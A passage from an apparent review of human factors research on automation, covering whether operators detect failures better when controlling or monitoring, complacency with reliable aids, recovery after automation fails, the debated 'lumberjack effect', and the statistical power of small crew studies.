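When the same people or crews work in both conditions, researchers can subtract each one's score in one condition from its score in the other and measure the effect in standard deviations of these differences. The smallest effect that n people or crews can reliably reveal is then roughly 2.8/√n. For eight crews this formula gives 0.99, but the proper calculation gives about 1.2, because eight differences give only a rough estimate of their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 20 seconds, eight crews can reliably reveal a delay of 24 seconds but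 will often miss one of 10 seconds.

The 0.4 is in standard deviations of the scores themselves, while the 1.2 is in standard deviations of the differences between each crew's two scores. If crews' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.7, the 1.2 is equivalent to about 0.9 on the first scale. The effect sought with eight crews is therefore still more than twice as large as 0.4.

Low power also distorts significant results. With eight crews, an observed difference has to exceed 0.84 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.46 standard deviations, only about one experiment in five will reach significance, and every one that does so in the right direction will overstate the effect by at least 80 per cent. Readers who see only the significant experiments will expect a much larger effect in the next one than they should.

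Experimenters can calculate how many people they need beforehand. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* did this before testing 52 recent graduates. Griffiths and colleagues instead used the same number of people as in their earlier study, 102. That is sensible for a replication, but detecting an interaction generally takes more people than detecting a simple difference between groups, so 102 may have been too few in both studies.

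### When a result is not significant

The two groups of students did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14), but the aids may still have affected accuracy differently. The observed difference was about 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 in the opposite direction to about 0.48. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with one as large as the effect on response time.

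In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that researchers who claim an effect is absent need enough statistical power to detect it, and should report that power. They made this point about a nuclear simulator study with eight crews in each condition.

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two conditions differ by enough to matter, rather than that they do not differ. The experimenter first chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice, say 0.3 standard deviations, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies wholly between −0.3 and 0.3. For the students' accuracy, that interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.44, so the data show neither that the aids are equivalent in accuracy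 nor that they differ.

An experiment with eight crews will rarely pass such a test. Even if the crews' average scores in the two conditions were identical, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend 0.67 standard deviations of the paired differences on either side of zero. An experimenter who cares about smaller differences needs more crews.

*Bayesian analysis* compares the two possibilities using the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. A value of 10 favours an effect as strongly as a value of 0.1 favours no effect, whereas a p-value can never count in favour of no effect. The result depends on how large an effect the experimenter considers plausible, which has to be stated in advance. For the students' accuracy, suppose that any real effect comes from a normal distribution centred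 on zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the data favour no effect by about 1.3 to 1. If it is 1, so that very large effects also count as plausible, the data favour no effect by about 2.4 to 1. Researchers commonly treat anything below 3 to 1 as weak evidence, so someone who expected the higher-degree aid to make people miss more conflicts has little reason to change their mind.

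## Do people detect failures better when controlling or when watching?

Automation gives an operator more time to look for failures, but takes away the direct experience of how the machine responds to the controls. In the late 1970s, two groups of American researchers tried to find out which matters more. One group found that people detected failures faster when they watched an automatic controller, while the other found that they were faster when they controlled the system themselves.

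### Landing without a view of the runway

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, used a simulated landing approach in low visibility. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reports that fifteen professional pilots flew some approaches entirely on autopilot, some with the autopilot controlling only the left-right path or only the pitch and descent, and the rest entirely by hand. The wind ranged from calm to gusts of 30 knots. On some approaches the experimenters introduced a failure on one axis, which Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, calls subtle and slow.

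Pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the affected axis than when they were flying it themselves. Gawron reports that they missed failures only on axes they were flying by hand.

Ephrath and Curry also found that workload was lowest when the pilot monitored a fully automatic approach and highest when the pilot actively controlled the aircraft. Gawron wrongly states in a review that workload increased dramatically with the amount of automation. Anyone who relied on the review would think that monitoring pilots detected failures faster despite being busier.

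Ephrath and Curry concluded that whether pilots were controlling or watching affected detection more than workload did, although the lighter workload is an obvious explanation for the faster detection. The approaches with one axis on autopilot help separate the two effects, because a pilot flying only the left-right path has the same workload whether the failure then occurs on that axis or on the other. The comparison is not perfect, because left-right failures took longer to detect than pitch failures at similar workloads.

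### Following a target with a joystick

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, used a much simpler task. Five students from a basic flying course saw a target moving around a small screen. In one condition they used a joystick to keep a cursor on the target while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. In the other they watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot for each student until it tracked about as accurately as the student.

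The failure was a change in how the cursor responded to the joystick. Engineers write the relation between the two as:

Y = (1 − a)/s + a/s²

The term with 1/s makes the joystick's position set the cursor's speed, and the term with 1/s² makes it set the cursor's acceleration. The failure raised a from 0.3 to 0.9. Before the failure, holding the joystick to the right mostly moved the cursor right at a steady speed. Afterwards, it mostly made the cursor accelerate, and the student had to push the other way to stop it. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the failure counted as missed and the cursor went back to normal.

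Each student met 30 failures while controlling and 30 while watching, without any other task to do. Averaged over the five students, the results were:

| | Controlling | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 48% | 69% |
| False alarms per six-second interval | 12% | 14% |
| Speed of detection | Much faster | Slower |

Wickens and Kessel judged controlling to be better overall because it was much faster and, on their measure, only slightly less accurate. That judgment seems generous, since students missed about half of the failures while controlling and less than a third while watching, with similar numbers of false alarms. The average speed also leaves out the missed failures, which may make controlling look better than it is. The first experiment is stronger evidence that controlling makes people quick than that it makes them better at detecting failures.

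The second experiment, reported in Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, gave a clearer result. It used separate groups because the five students in the first experiment had learned both to control and to watch, and could have carried habits from one to the other. Eighteen students took part for six days each. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched for three, another watched and then controlled, and a third watched throughout.

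During the first three days, the students who controlled were faster and more accurate than those who watched. Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy into one score, and the controllers' advantage on this score was about five times as large as in the first experiment. Watchers had scored about the same in both experiments, so the increase came from the controllers performing better.

Students who had spent three days controlling the cursor also detected failures better while watching than students who had only watched. Students who had watched first had a small advantage on their first day of controlling, but it was gone by the second day and was not statistically reliable. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, likewise reported that skill carried over only from controlling to watching. This uneven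 carry-over is a good reason to trust the results from the separate groups over those from the five students who did both. Each comparison involved only about a dozen people.

### Why controlling helped

Wickens and Kessel thought that the students could feel the failure through *proprioception*, the sense of the position, movement and effort of one's own limbs. When the cursor began to respond differently, students had to change how they moved the joystick to keep the cursor on target, and they could notice this change before they noticed the error on the screen. Recordings from the first experiment fit this idea, because students moved the joystick faster within a second or two of a failure, and those movements were associated with earlier detection. However, the correlations were modest, and students who already suspected a failure might have moved the joystick faster for that reason.

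Kessel and Wickens then tested the idea in an experiment that Gawron describes, using one joystick with 520 grams of resistance and another with none. If people detected failures from the effort in their hands, they should have done worse with the free-moving joystick, but they did not. This makes resistance an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out proprioception, because people using a free-moving joystick can still feel where their hand is and how fast it is moving. They also know which movement they intended and can compare it with what the cursor does.

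*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) separated feeling the controls from operating them. Ten people watched a cursor and three moving targets and had to identify which target an operator behind a barrier was following. Sometimes they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's. At other times they only saw the joystick move, or it stayed still. They were right 88 per cent of the time when they felt it move, 85 per cent when they only saw it move and 87 per cent when it stayed still. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was significant.

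The participants did not have to detect a failure. The operator also tracked more accurately in some conditions than in others, which affected how easy the targets were to identify. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the idea that a supervisor would benefit from feeling the automation's commands.

In a 1980 experiment that Gawron also describes, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task while they watched or controlled. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while watching, but a second tracking task did not. When people were controlling, the second tracking task made them worse instead. Wickens and Kessel inferred that watching draws mainly on perception and thought, whereas detecting failures while controlling draws more on the capacity to respond. If so, automation may change the kind of workload an operator has without reducing it.

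Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, tested the part of this claim about watching. People responded as quickly as they could to a signal, either on its own or while also monitoring an autopilot for failures. Making the signal harder to see slowed their responses more when they were also monitoring, but making the response more complicated slowed them by the same amount in both cases. This is what we would expect if monitoring competes with seeing the signal but not with making the response.

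The effect of a second tracking task was less consistent. The extra task increased the advantage of controlling in an early test by Wickens and Kessel with three people, made no clear difference with five people, and harmed the controllers more than the watchers with eighteen. The groups were too small to show whether these differences are real or due to chance.

### Rouse's reconciliation

The failures in the two research programmes produced different cues. Wickens and Kessel describe the landing failure as a gradual displacement of the aircraft's path, which pilots could correct without changing how they flew, so handling the controls would have given them little evidence of the failure. The cursor failure, by contrast, forced people to change their technique. Flying an approach on instruments also took much more attention than following one target.

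In 1981 the engineer William Rouse combined these points in a conjecture that Gawron quotes. He proposed that controlling helps people detect failures if the control task supplies cues that directly reveal them and the workload is low enough for people to use those cues. Otherwise, he thought, controlling only takes attention away from the search. Curry and Ephrath had already predicted, in a passage that Micalizzi quotes, that watchers would detect failures faster than controllers if steering required a lot of attention to the displays, if controllers adapted slowly, or if the evidence of failure was faint compared with the noise.

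Rouse's conjecture explains both sets of results, but he already knew they disagreed when he proposed it, so the fit is weak support. The part about cues has more evidence than the part about workload. Wickens and Kessel suspected in 1977 that workload explained the disagreement and added the second task to test this. The five students did worse with the second task in both conditions, but they were still faster when controlling.

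### A test with airline pilots

A stronger test would give the same people one failure they can feel through the controls and another they can see on an instrument. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this with twenty professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. The pilots faced each of two gradual problems both when flying by hand and when on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all its power over a minute, and a gauge showed the loss. In the other, ice built up and slowly tipped the nose upwards, with no obvious sign on the displays. The pilots believed they were judging the simulator's realism. Between the test flights they flew others, some with no problem at all.

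| Problem | Mean detection time on autopilot | Mean detection time by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 0.89 |
| Icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds | 0.058 |

On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed the engine failure from the gauge. When flying by hand, only seven did, and the rest noticed the aircraft rolling or turning. The autopilot seems to have given pilots more time to scan the instruments, while flying by hand let them feel the problem. Neither group noticed the failure faster overall. With icing, pilots on autopilot had no useful gauge, and eight noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two of those flying by hand.

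The results are in the direction Rouse would have predicted. But the advantage of manual control for icing narrowly missed significance, and van den Eijkel and colleagues did not directly test whether manual control helped more with icing than with the engine failure. The experiment therefore neither clearly replicates nor contradicts Kessel and Wickens.

Controlling can also hide a failure. The two pilots who noticed the ice late while flying by hand appear to have kept correcting for it without realising. Wickens and Kessel warned in 1977 that if people adapt to a failure well enough, the error on the display disappears, leaving only the weaker evidence they feel through their hands.

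In this simulator the control column moved whenever the autopilot steered, as it does in most current aircraft but not in some newer ones. During the icing flights on autopilot, the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem an average of 23 seconds earlier than the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may already have been more watchful. A simple follow-up could settle this by telling a randomly chosen half of the pilots to hold it.

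### Steady automation and complacency

Wickens and Kessel's students met four to six failures every two and a half minutes and had nothing else to look for. Operators whose automation rarely fails have less reason to keep looking, as do drivers whose automated cars may one day fail silently. Gawron describes a study in which people tracked a target, managed fuel and either dealt with engine malfunctions themselves or monitored automation that did so. They detected 70 per cent of the malfunctions when responsible for finding them, but less than 40 per cent when backing up the automation. Pilots monitoring the automation detected just under 60 per cent.

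These figures can exaggerate how much less people check when automation is on. If automation handles seven of every eight malfunctions, people have only one left to catch. With so few to catch, they have good reason to require stronger evidence before reporting one, so they could miss more malfunctions even if they looked at the gauges just as often.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether the pattern of an automated system's reliability affects how well people detect its failures. They ran two experiments with forty people in total, using a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In the first, participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand over four 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5 or 56.25 per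 cent throughout for some participants, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for the others.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent. The gap appeared after roughly twenty minutes. The variable automation's average reliability was between the two constant levels, so the difference was not simply due to one group having a better aid.

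In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore not too hard to see, and constant reliability does not by itself stop people from noticing them, at least over sessions of this length. People missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention. The result fits Parasuraman and Riley's later list of influences on how people monitor automation, which includes workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state is.

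Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh called the effect automation-induced complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone checked too little. A person with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. If each malfunction is visible for ten seconds and a participant glances at the gauges every thirty, the participant will catch about a third of them. We can't judge from the detection rate alone whether the participant should look more often. That depends on how often malfunctions occur, how much harm a miss does, and how much the tracking and fuel tasks would suffer from more frequent glances.

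The objection is right about what the word complacency requires. But the group with automation whose reliability changed caught far more failures while doing the same three tasks, so constant reliability did change people's behaviour, whether or not the change counts as complacency. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much checking was enough. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey came close to supplying a standard for this in 2008. They gave people an aid that diagnosed faults. They then worked out which readings someone would need to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of them people looked at.

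### Taking over after the aid has gone

An operator who notices a failure at once may still be slow to deal with it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a car navigation task in which people chose between routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to reach a recommendation. They compared five levels of control:

- the person decided without help
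- the system made recommendations and the person decided
- the system decided but acted only if the person agreed
- the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it
- the system decided and acted with no opportunity for the person to intervene.

The expert system then stopped working, and everyone had to choose routes unaided. Endsley and Kiris timed their decisions and questioned them about the situation. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves, and those who had worked at intermediate levels generally fell between the two. Under full automation, people also understood the situation less well, although they were no worse at reporting the basic facts.

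Endsley and Kiris inferred from this last result that inattention was probably not the cause, because inattentive people should have known fewer of the facts. Missing feedback was also unlikely, because people had the same information at every level. They concluded that people understand a situation less well when they passively receive decisions than when they work them out, and so can be out of the loop even while looking at all the right information.

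Lack of practice could also explain the delay. People who had been choosing routes themselves had spent the session doing what the test required, while the full-automation group had not. That group might have been slow on the first decision even if they had understood the situation perfectly. Kessel and Wickens had the reverse problem in their experiment, where three days of controlling gave people both practice and a better knowledge of how the cursor behaved. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the full-automation group solve unrelated route problems by hand just before the system fails. If they were then as fast as everybody else, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

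## Does more automation improve routine work but worsen recovery from failure?

When Endsley and Kiris's expert system stopped working, people who had left every decision to it took longer to choose routes than those who had been deciding for themselves. Christopher Wickens generalised such results into a prediction called the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but situation awareness and performance after a return to manual control should get worse. For example, Wickens and colleagues expect a more automated surgical navigation aid to make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but to do more harm when it fails.

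Automation that does more of a task should reduce the operator's workload, unless managing the automation creates new work. With less to do, operators may turn their attention to other things and lose track of the automated task. They may also remember less about the situation when they no longer choose the actions themselves.

A designer needs to know whether recovery worsens with more automation, and how steeply. If it hardly worsens until automation takes over almost everything, the designer can automate most of the task with little effect on recovery. The frequency of failures also matters. Suppose an aid saves 8 seconds on each of 99 routine faults and fails on the hundredth. It saves time overall unless the failure causes more than about 13 minutes of delay. But in a nuclear plant, a few seconds saved on routine faults may not make up for a single late response.

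### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to test the prediction. They searched for work from 1990 onwards and included experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant outcome. They ranked one system above another if it automated a later stage of the task, had more authority within a stage, or both. This rule could rank the systems compared in every experiment. Working by hand always ranked lowest, so some results may reflect the difference between having automation and having none.

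Few of the experiments reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions on each outcome too, giving two conditions different ranks only if they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings:

τ = (C − D) / √[(N − Tₓ)(N − Tᵧ)]

N is the number of pairs of conditions. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition ranks higher on the outcome, and D is the number in which it ranks lower. Tₓ is the number of pairs tied on automation, and Tᵧ is the number tied on the outcome. Suppose an experiment compares three aids that differ in automation, and people perform significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie on performance. Then N is 3, C is 2, D is 0, Tₓ is 0 and Tᵧ is 1, so τ is 2/√6, or 0.82.

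This measure ignores the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1, so a reliable gain of one second counts as much as a reliable gain of one minute. Onnasch and colleagues averaged τ across experiments for each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | Published one-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |
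| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Routine performance, secondary task | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Return-to-manual performance, secondary task | 3 | 0 | |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is strong, but the evidence for its costs is weaker. The tests of those costs were one-tailed, meaning they considered only the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness. The published p-value for workload also seems wrong, because the t of −1.28 that Onnasch and colleagues report for 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11. Two of those experiments found that workload rose strongly with more automation.

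Another weakness of the situation awareness result is that Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice as measures of situation awareness, alongside direct tests such as SAGAT. They reasoned that people who make these errors have not realised that the automation is mistaken. That is plausible, but people can also make them for other reasons, such as deciding to trust the aid over their own reading of the instruments.

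Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the costs are most likely to appear when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, so the conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis but has little evidence to support it.

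### Repairing a space capsule's life support

One of those two Berlin experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), shows how hard it is to locate the decline. In it, 56 engineering students operated a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The student controlled the affected subsystem during the repair, which took a minute. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

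After a day of training, the experimenters randomly assigned 14 students to each of four conditions:

- no aid
- a diagnosis aid, which named the fault
- an advice aid, which named the fault and listed the necessary actions
- an acting aid, which also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them.

Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the aids helped in the middle three. Each block had six faults, matched for difficulty, and the aids correctly diagnosed all 18 in the middle blocks. At the end of the fourth block, an extra fault occurred and the aids diagnosed it wrongly. The experimenters had told students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

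| Outcome | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 43% | 50% | 36% |

As predicted, the aids improved routine work. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those without one, and reported a larger fall in workload. The acting aid brought the largest gains, partly because it controlled the oxygen for the student. Its users also ordered repairs sooner. All the aids gave the same diagnoses, so this was only because its users accepted them faster. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the steps needed to check the diagnosis.

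Performance suffered little after the aids were removed. In the fifth block, the three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately or quickly they diagnosed faults by hand. They differed only in controlling the oxygen, which students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid did better than in the first block, while those who had used the acting aid did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues combined the diagnosis and advice groups for this comparison, and the difference was just significant.

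The decline appeared one stage of automation later here than in the 2014 meta-analysis. The advice aid selected actions, but its users recovered as well as those whose aid only diagnosed faults. Only the users whose aid carried out the actions had gone three blocks without controlling the oxygen themselves. Lack of practice could therefore explain their worse recovery without any loss of situation awareness, as it could in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

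The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students with an aid, while one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The aids therefore did harm when they were wrong, but the harm did not increase with the degree of automation. With 14 students in each group, only a very large difference between the aids would have been statistically significant.

Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to show that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

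Their second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the acting aid. The aid gave each student either five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half of the students also received one wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had been.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure later checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Those who had seen the failure kept checking even after their trust had largely recovered. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but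 only one of them could correctly report what the readings showed.

These results suggest that letting operators see the automation fail during training could be an alternative to reducing the degree of automation. The error rates are less dependable. In the first experiment, the acting aid misled five of 14 students. In the second, where students had an extra practice session, it misled only three of the 22 who met their first failure after a similar number of correct diagnoses.

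### Nuclear crews and the stuck valve

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals in a control room. They argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from the parts. If so, a larger meta-analysis of simple tasks would not help, and only experiments in realistic control rooms could answer the question.

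Jamieson and Skraaning therefore re-examined four older experiments with nuclear simulators, which they describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for unusually poor performance or awareness and had process experts review the likely cases. They did not find the out-of-the-loop performance problems they had expected.

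In another experiment, from 1998, plant experts had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting and timing what the automatic devices and the operators did, but they could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. They thought this suggested that the level of automation might not exist separately from the work. It may show only that nobody can rank whole scenarios reliably, although an experimenter can still rank versions of one aid.

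*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reports the main test, using data from an experiment run in 2002. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator with versions of one aid, a computerised procedure system that helped them carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Every crew followed the procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of automation, completing the four conditions in random order.

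In each scenario, the stuck relief valve described earlier halted the automated procedure, and the crew had to close a block valve.

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No significant effect |
| Task performance after the failure | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness questionnaire | Lower | Higher |
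| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | No explicit prediction | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | No explicit prediction | More difficulty |

The situation awareness result directly contradicted the prediction. The researchers measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire, the successor to Halden's eye-movement measure. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers then scored whether each operator agreed with plant experts, who had decided beforehand which readings mattered.

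Jamieson and Skraaning reported that awareness rose steadily with automation, a linear trend that explained 30 per cent of the variation (p = 0.01). The overall test for any difference among the four conditions gave weaker evidence (p = 0.05), and its F value of 2.68 corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variation. The test appears to have treated operators as separate observations. But members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so the data contain fewer independent observations than operators.

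Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and colleagues raised five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. Endsley and Loft joined the debate in 2024.

### Did the automation fail?

The first objection is that the valve failed, not the automation. Wickens and colleagues say a proper test would have made the procedure system disappear, suggest wrong steps or fail to report a critical state. They argue that a working aid for managing faults should, if anything, help crews more as it becomes more automated.

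Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve prevented the automation from doing its job, and that many real failures happen this way. The dispute led them to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which introduced the taxonomy described earlier. Endsley rejects most of their case but agrees with them on this point. The 2014 meta-analysis also began with a broad definition of failure, which included automation that does not achieve the desired outcome because people use it in circumstances it was not intended for.

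The objection therefore narrows the conclusion without invalidating the experiment. The crews had to cope with automation that could not continue, not with a wrong instruction like the one that misled the students in Berlin.

### No measure of routine work

The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better routine performance and worse recovery from failure. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that they did not measure routine performance in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the more automated procedures helped the crews during normal operation. If the procedures made no difference then, perhaps because the crews hardly used them, there would be no reason to expect them to affect recovery.

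This objection stands, but researchers can still test the other half of the prediction, that more automation worsens recovery from failure, without measuring routine performance.

An earlier experiment tested automated procedures in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Routine work was significantly more efficient with automated procedures, while recovery from failure, situation awareness and workload did not change significantly. But the reported statistics imply only about six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial worsening in any of these three. Jamieson and Skraaning also say that most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

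### What the questionnaire measured

The situation awareness result has attracted the most criticism. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that crews answered the questionnaire after the scenario, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong, so their answers can't show what they knew when they needed to act. Loft doubts that a score based on agreement with experts can capture the awareness needed to monitor automation as events unfold.

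Jamieson and Skraaning reply that nobody has adequately validated any measure of situation awareness for process control. They say the valve was a problem throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They add that the questionnaire detected differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment. They also think their critics apply a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis accepted indirect signs of awareness such as errors.

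General knowledge of the plant cannot easily explain the result, because the same operators worked in all four conditions. But a more automated procedure might have shown them which readings mattered, in which case the questionnaire would partly have measured what was on the screen. Criticising the questionnaire while accepting a weak measure in the meta-analysis is a double standard, but that is a reason to trust the meta-analysis less and does not strengthen this finding.

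The objection to the questionnaire is therefore still valid. The experiment doesn't show that situation awareness, as usually defined, improved with automation, and it gives no evidence that awareness declined.

*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends situation awareness against critics who call it an invalid construct and cite weak correlations between its measures and performance. It accepts that every measure of human experience has limitations. This general defence doesn't show whether this questionnaire measured situation awareness.

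### The operators' own ratings

Operators said that the more automated procedures made cooperation with the automation worse and left them further out of the loop. In the published figures, the degree of automation accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in cooperation ratings and 20 per cent in out-of-the-loop ratings. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this evidence because it didn't suit their argument. Loft also gives the ratings weight, because experts manage their workload by changing how they work and may know that they are close to their limit before their performance suffers.

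Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack model predicts performance, not opinions. The operators might have disliked automation in general, found the new system unfamiliar or guessed what the experimenters hoped to hear.

The ratings can't show that recovery became slower, especially when the response times showed no slowing. But the operators were experienced and the effect on their ratings was large. A designer would be unwise to ignore the ratings, because a crew that copes with one stuck valve may have less capacity left for a second problem. The ratings are evidence of a drawback that the performance measures may have been too coarse, or the scenarios too easy, to reveal.

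### Eight crews

The most important result is the null result for the crews' recovery, but it comes from eight crews, and as calculated earlier, an experiment of that size will often miss effects that matter. Endsley also suggests that after the first stuck valve the crews would hardly have been surprised by the others, and that the order of conditions could have hidden a difference.

Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the statistical power may have been low, so they added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and repeated the analysis. They report that the power was then 94 per cent and that the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They also point out that they had randomised the order of conditions for each crew and that repetition did not make the task trivial.

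The larger analysis answers much of the objection, and Endsley does not address that analysis. But when Skraaning and Jamieson cite the power of 94 per cent against Endsley, they don't say which effect size they assumed. If they assumed a large effect, the analysis could still have missed a moderate one. A confidence interval for the delay, in seconds, would show which effects the data rule out. Using more scenarios also measures these eight crews more precisely, but it doesn't show how much other crews vary.

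One of Endsley's criticisms is wrong. She doubted the situation awareness result because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. Those intervals include differences between crews, which a within-subject comparison removes, so they can overlap even when every crew improves.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect is a probabilistic or a universal claim. Endsley argues that more automation makes trouble more likely but doesn't cause it every time, so a clear display or the absence of competing tasks could have protected the crews. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the model makes a universal prediction, and that its supporters can't defend it by adding conditions afterwards.

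One null result does not necessarily refute a probabilistic claim, but the claim still predicts worse recovery on average. If good displays or having only one task removes the effect, the model should include those conditions, because designers could use them. The 2014 meta-analysis tested both and found that neither displays nor the number of tasks made a clear difference, but it included so few experiments that it could have missed one.

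### Pilots, controllers and signallers

Other studies of trained operators give mixed results. The clearest support for the prediction comes from pilots. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two aids for dealing with ice in flight. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots responded correctly more often with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended actions.

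Jamieson and Skraaning list this experiment among those with realistic conditions, but their table records only its routine benefit. The table follows the meta-analysis, which defined return-to-manual performance as doing the task after the automation had completely broken down. That definition excludes how the pilots performed when their aid was present but wrong. Bad advice from an aid is at least as relevant to safety as losing the aid, so the experiment is better evidence for the lumberjack effect than either side's tables suggest.

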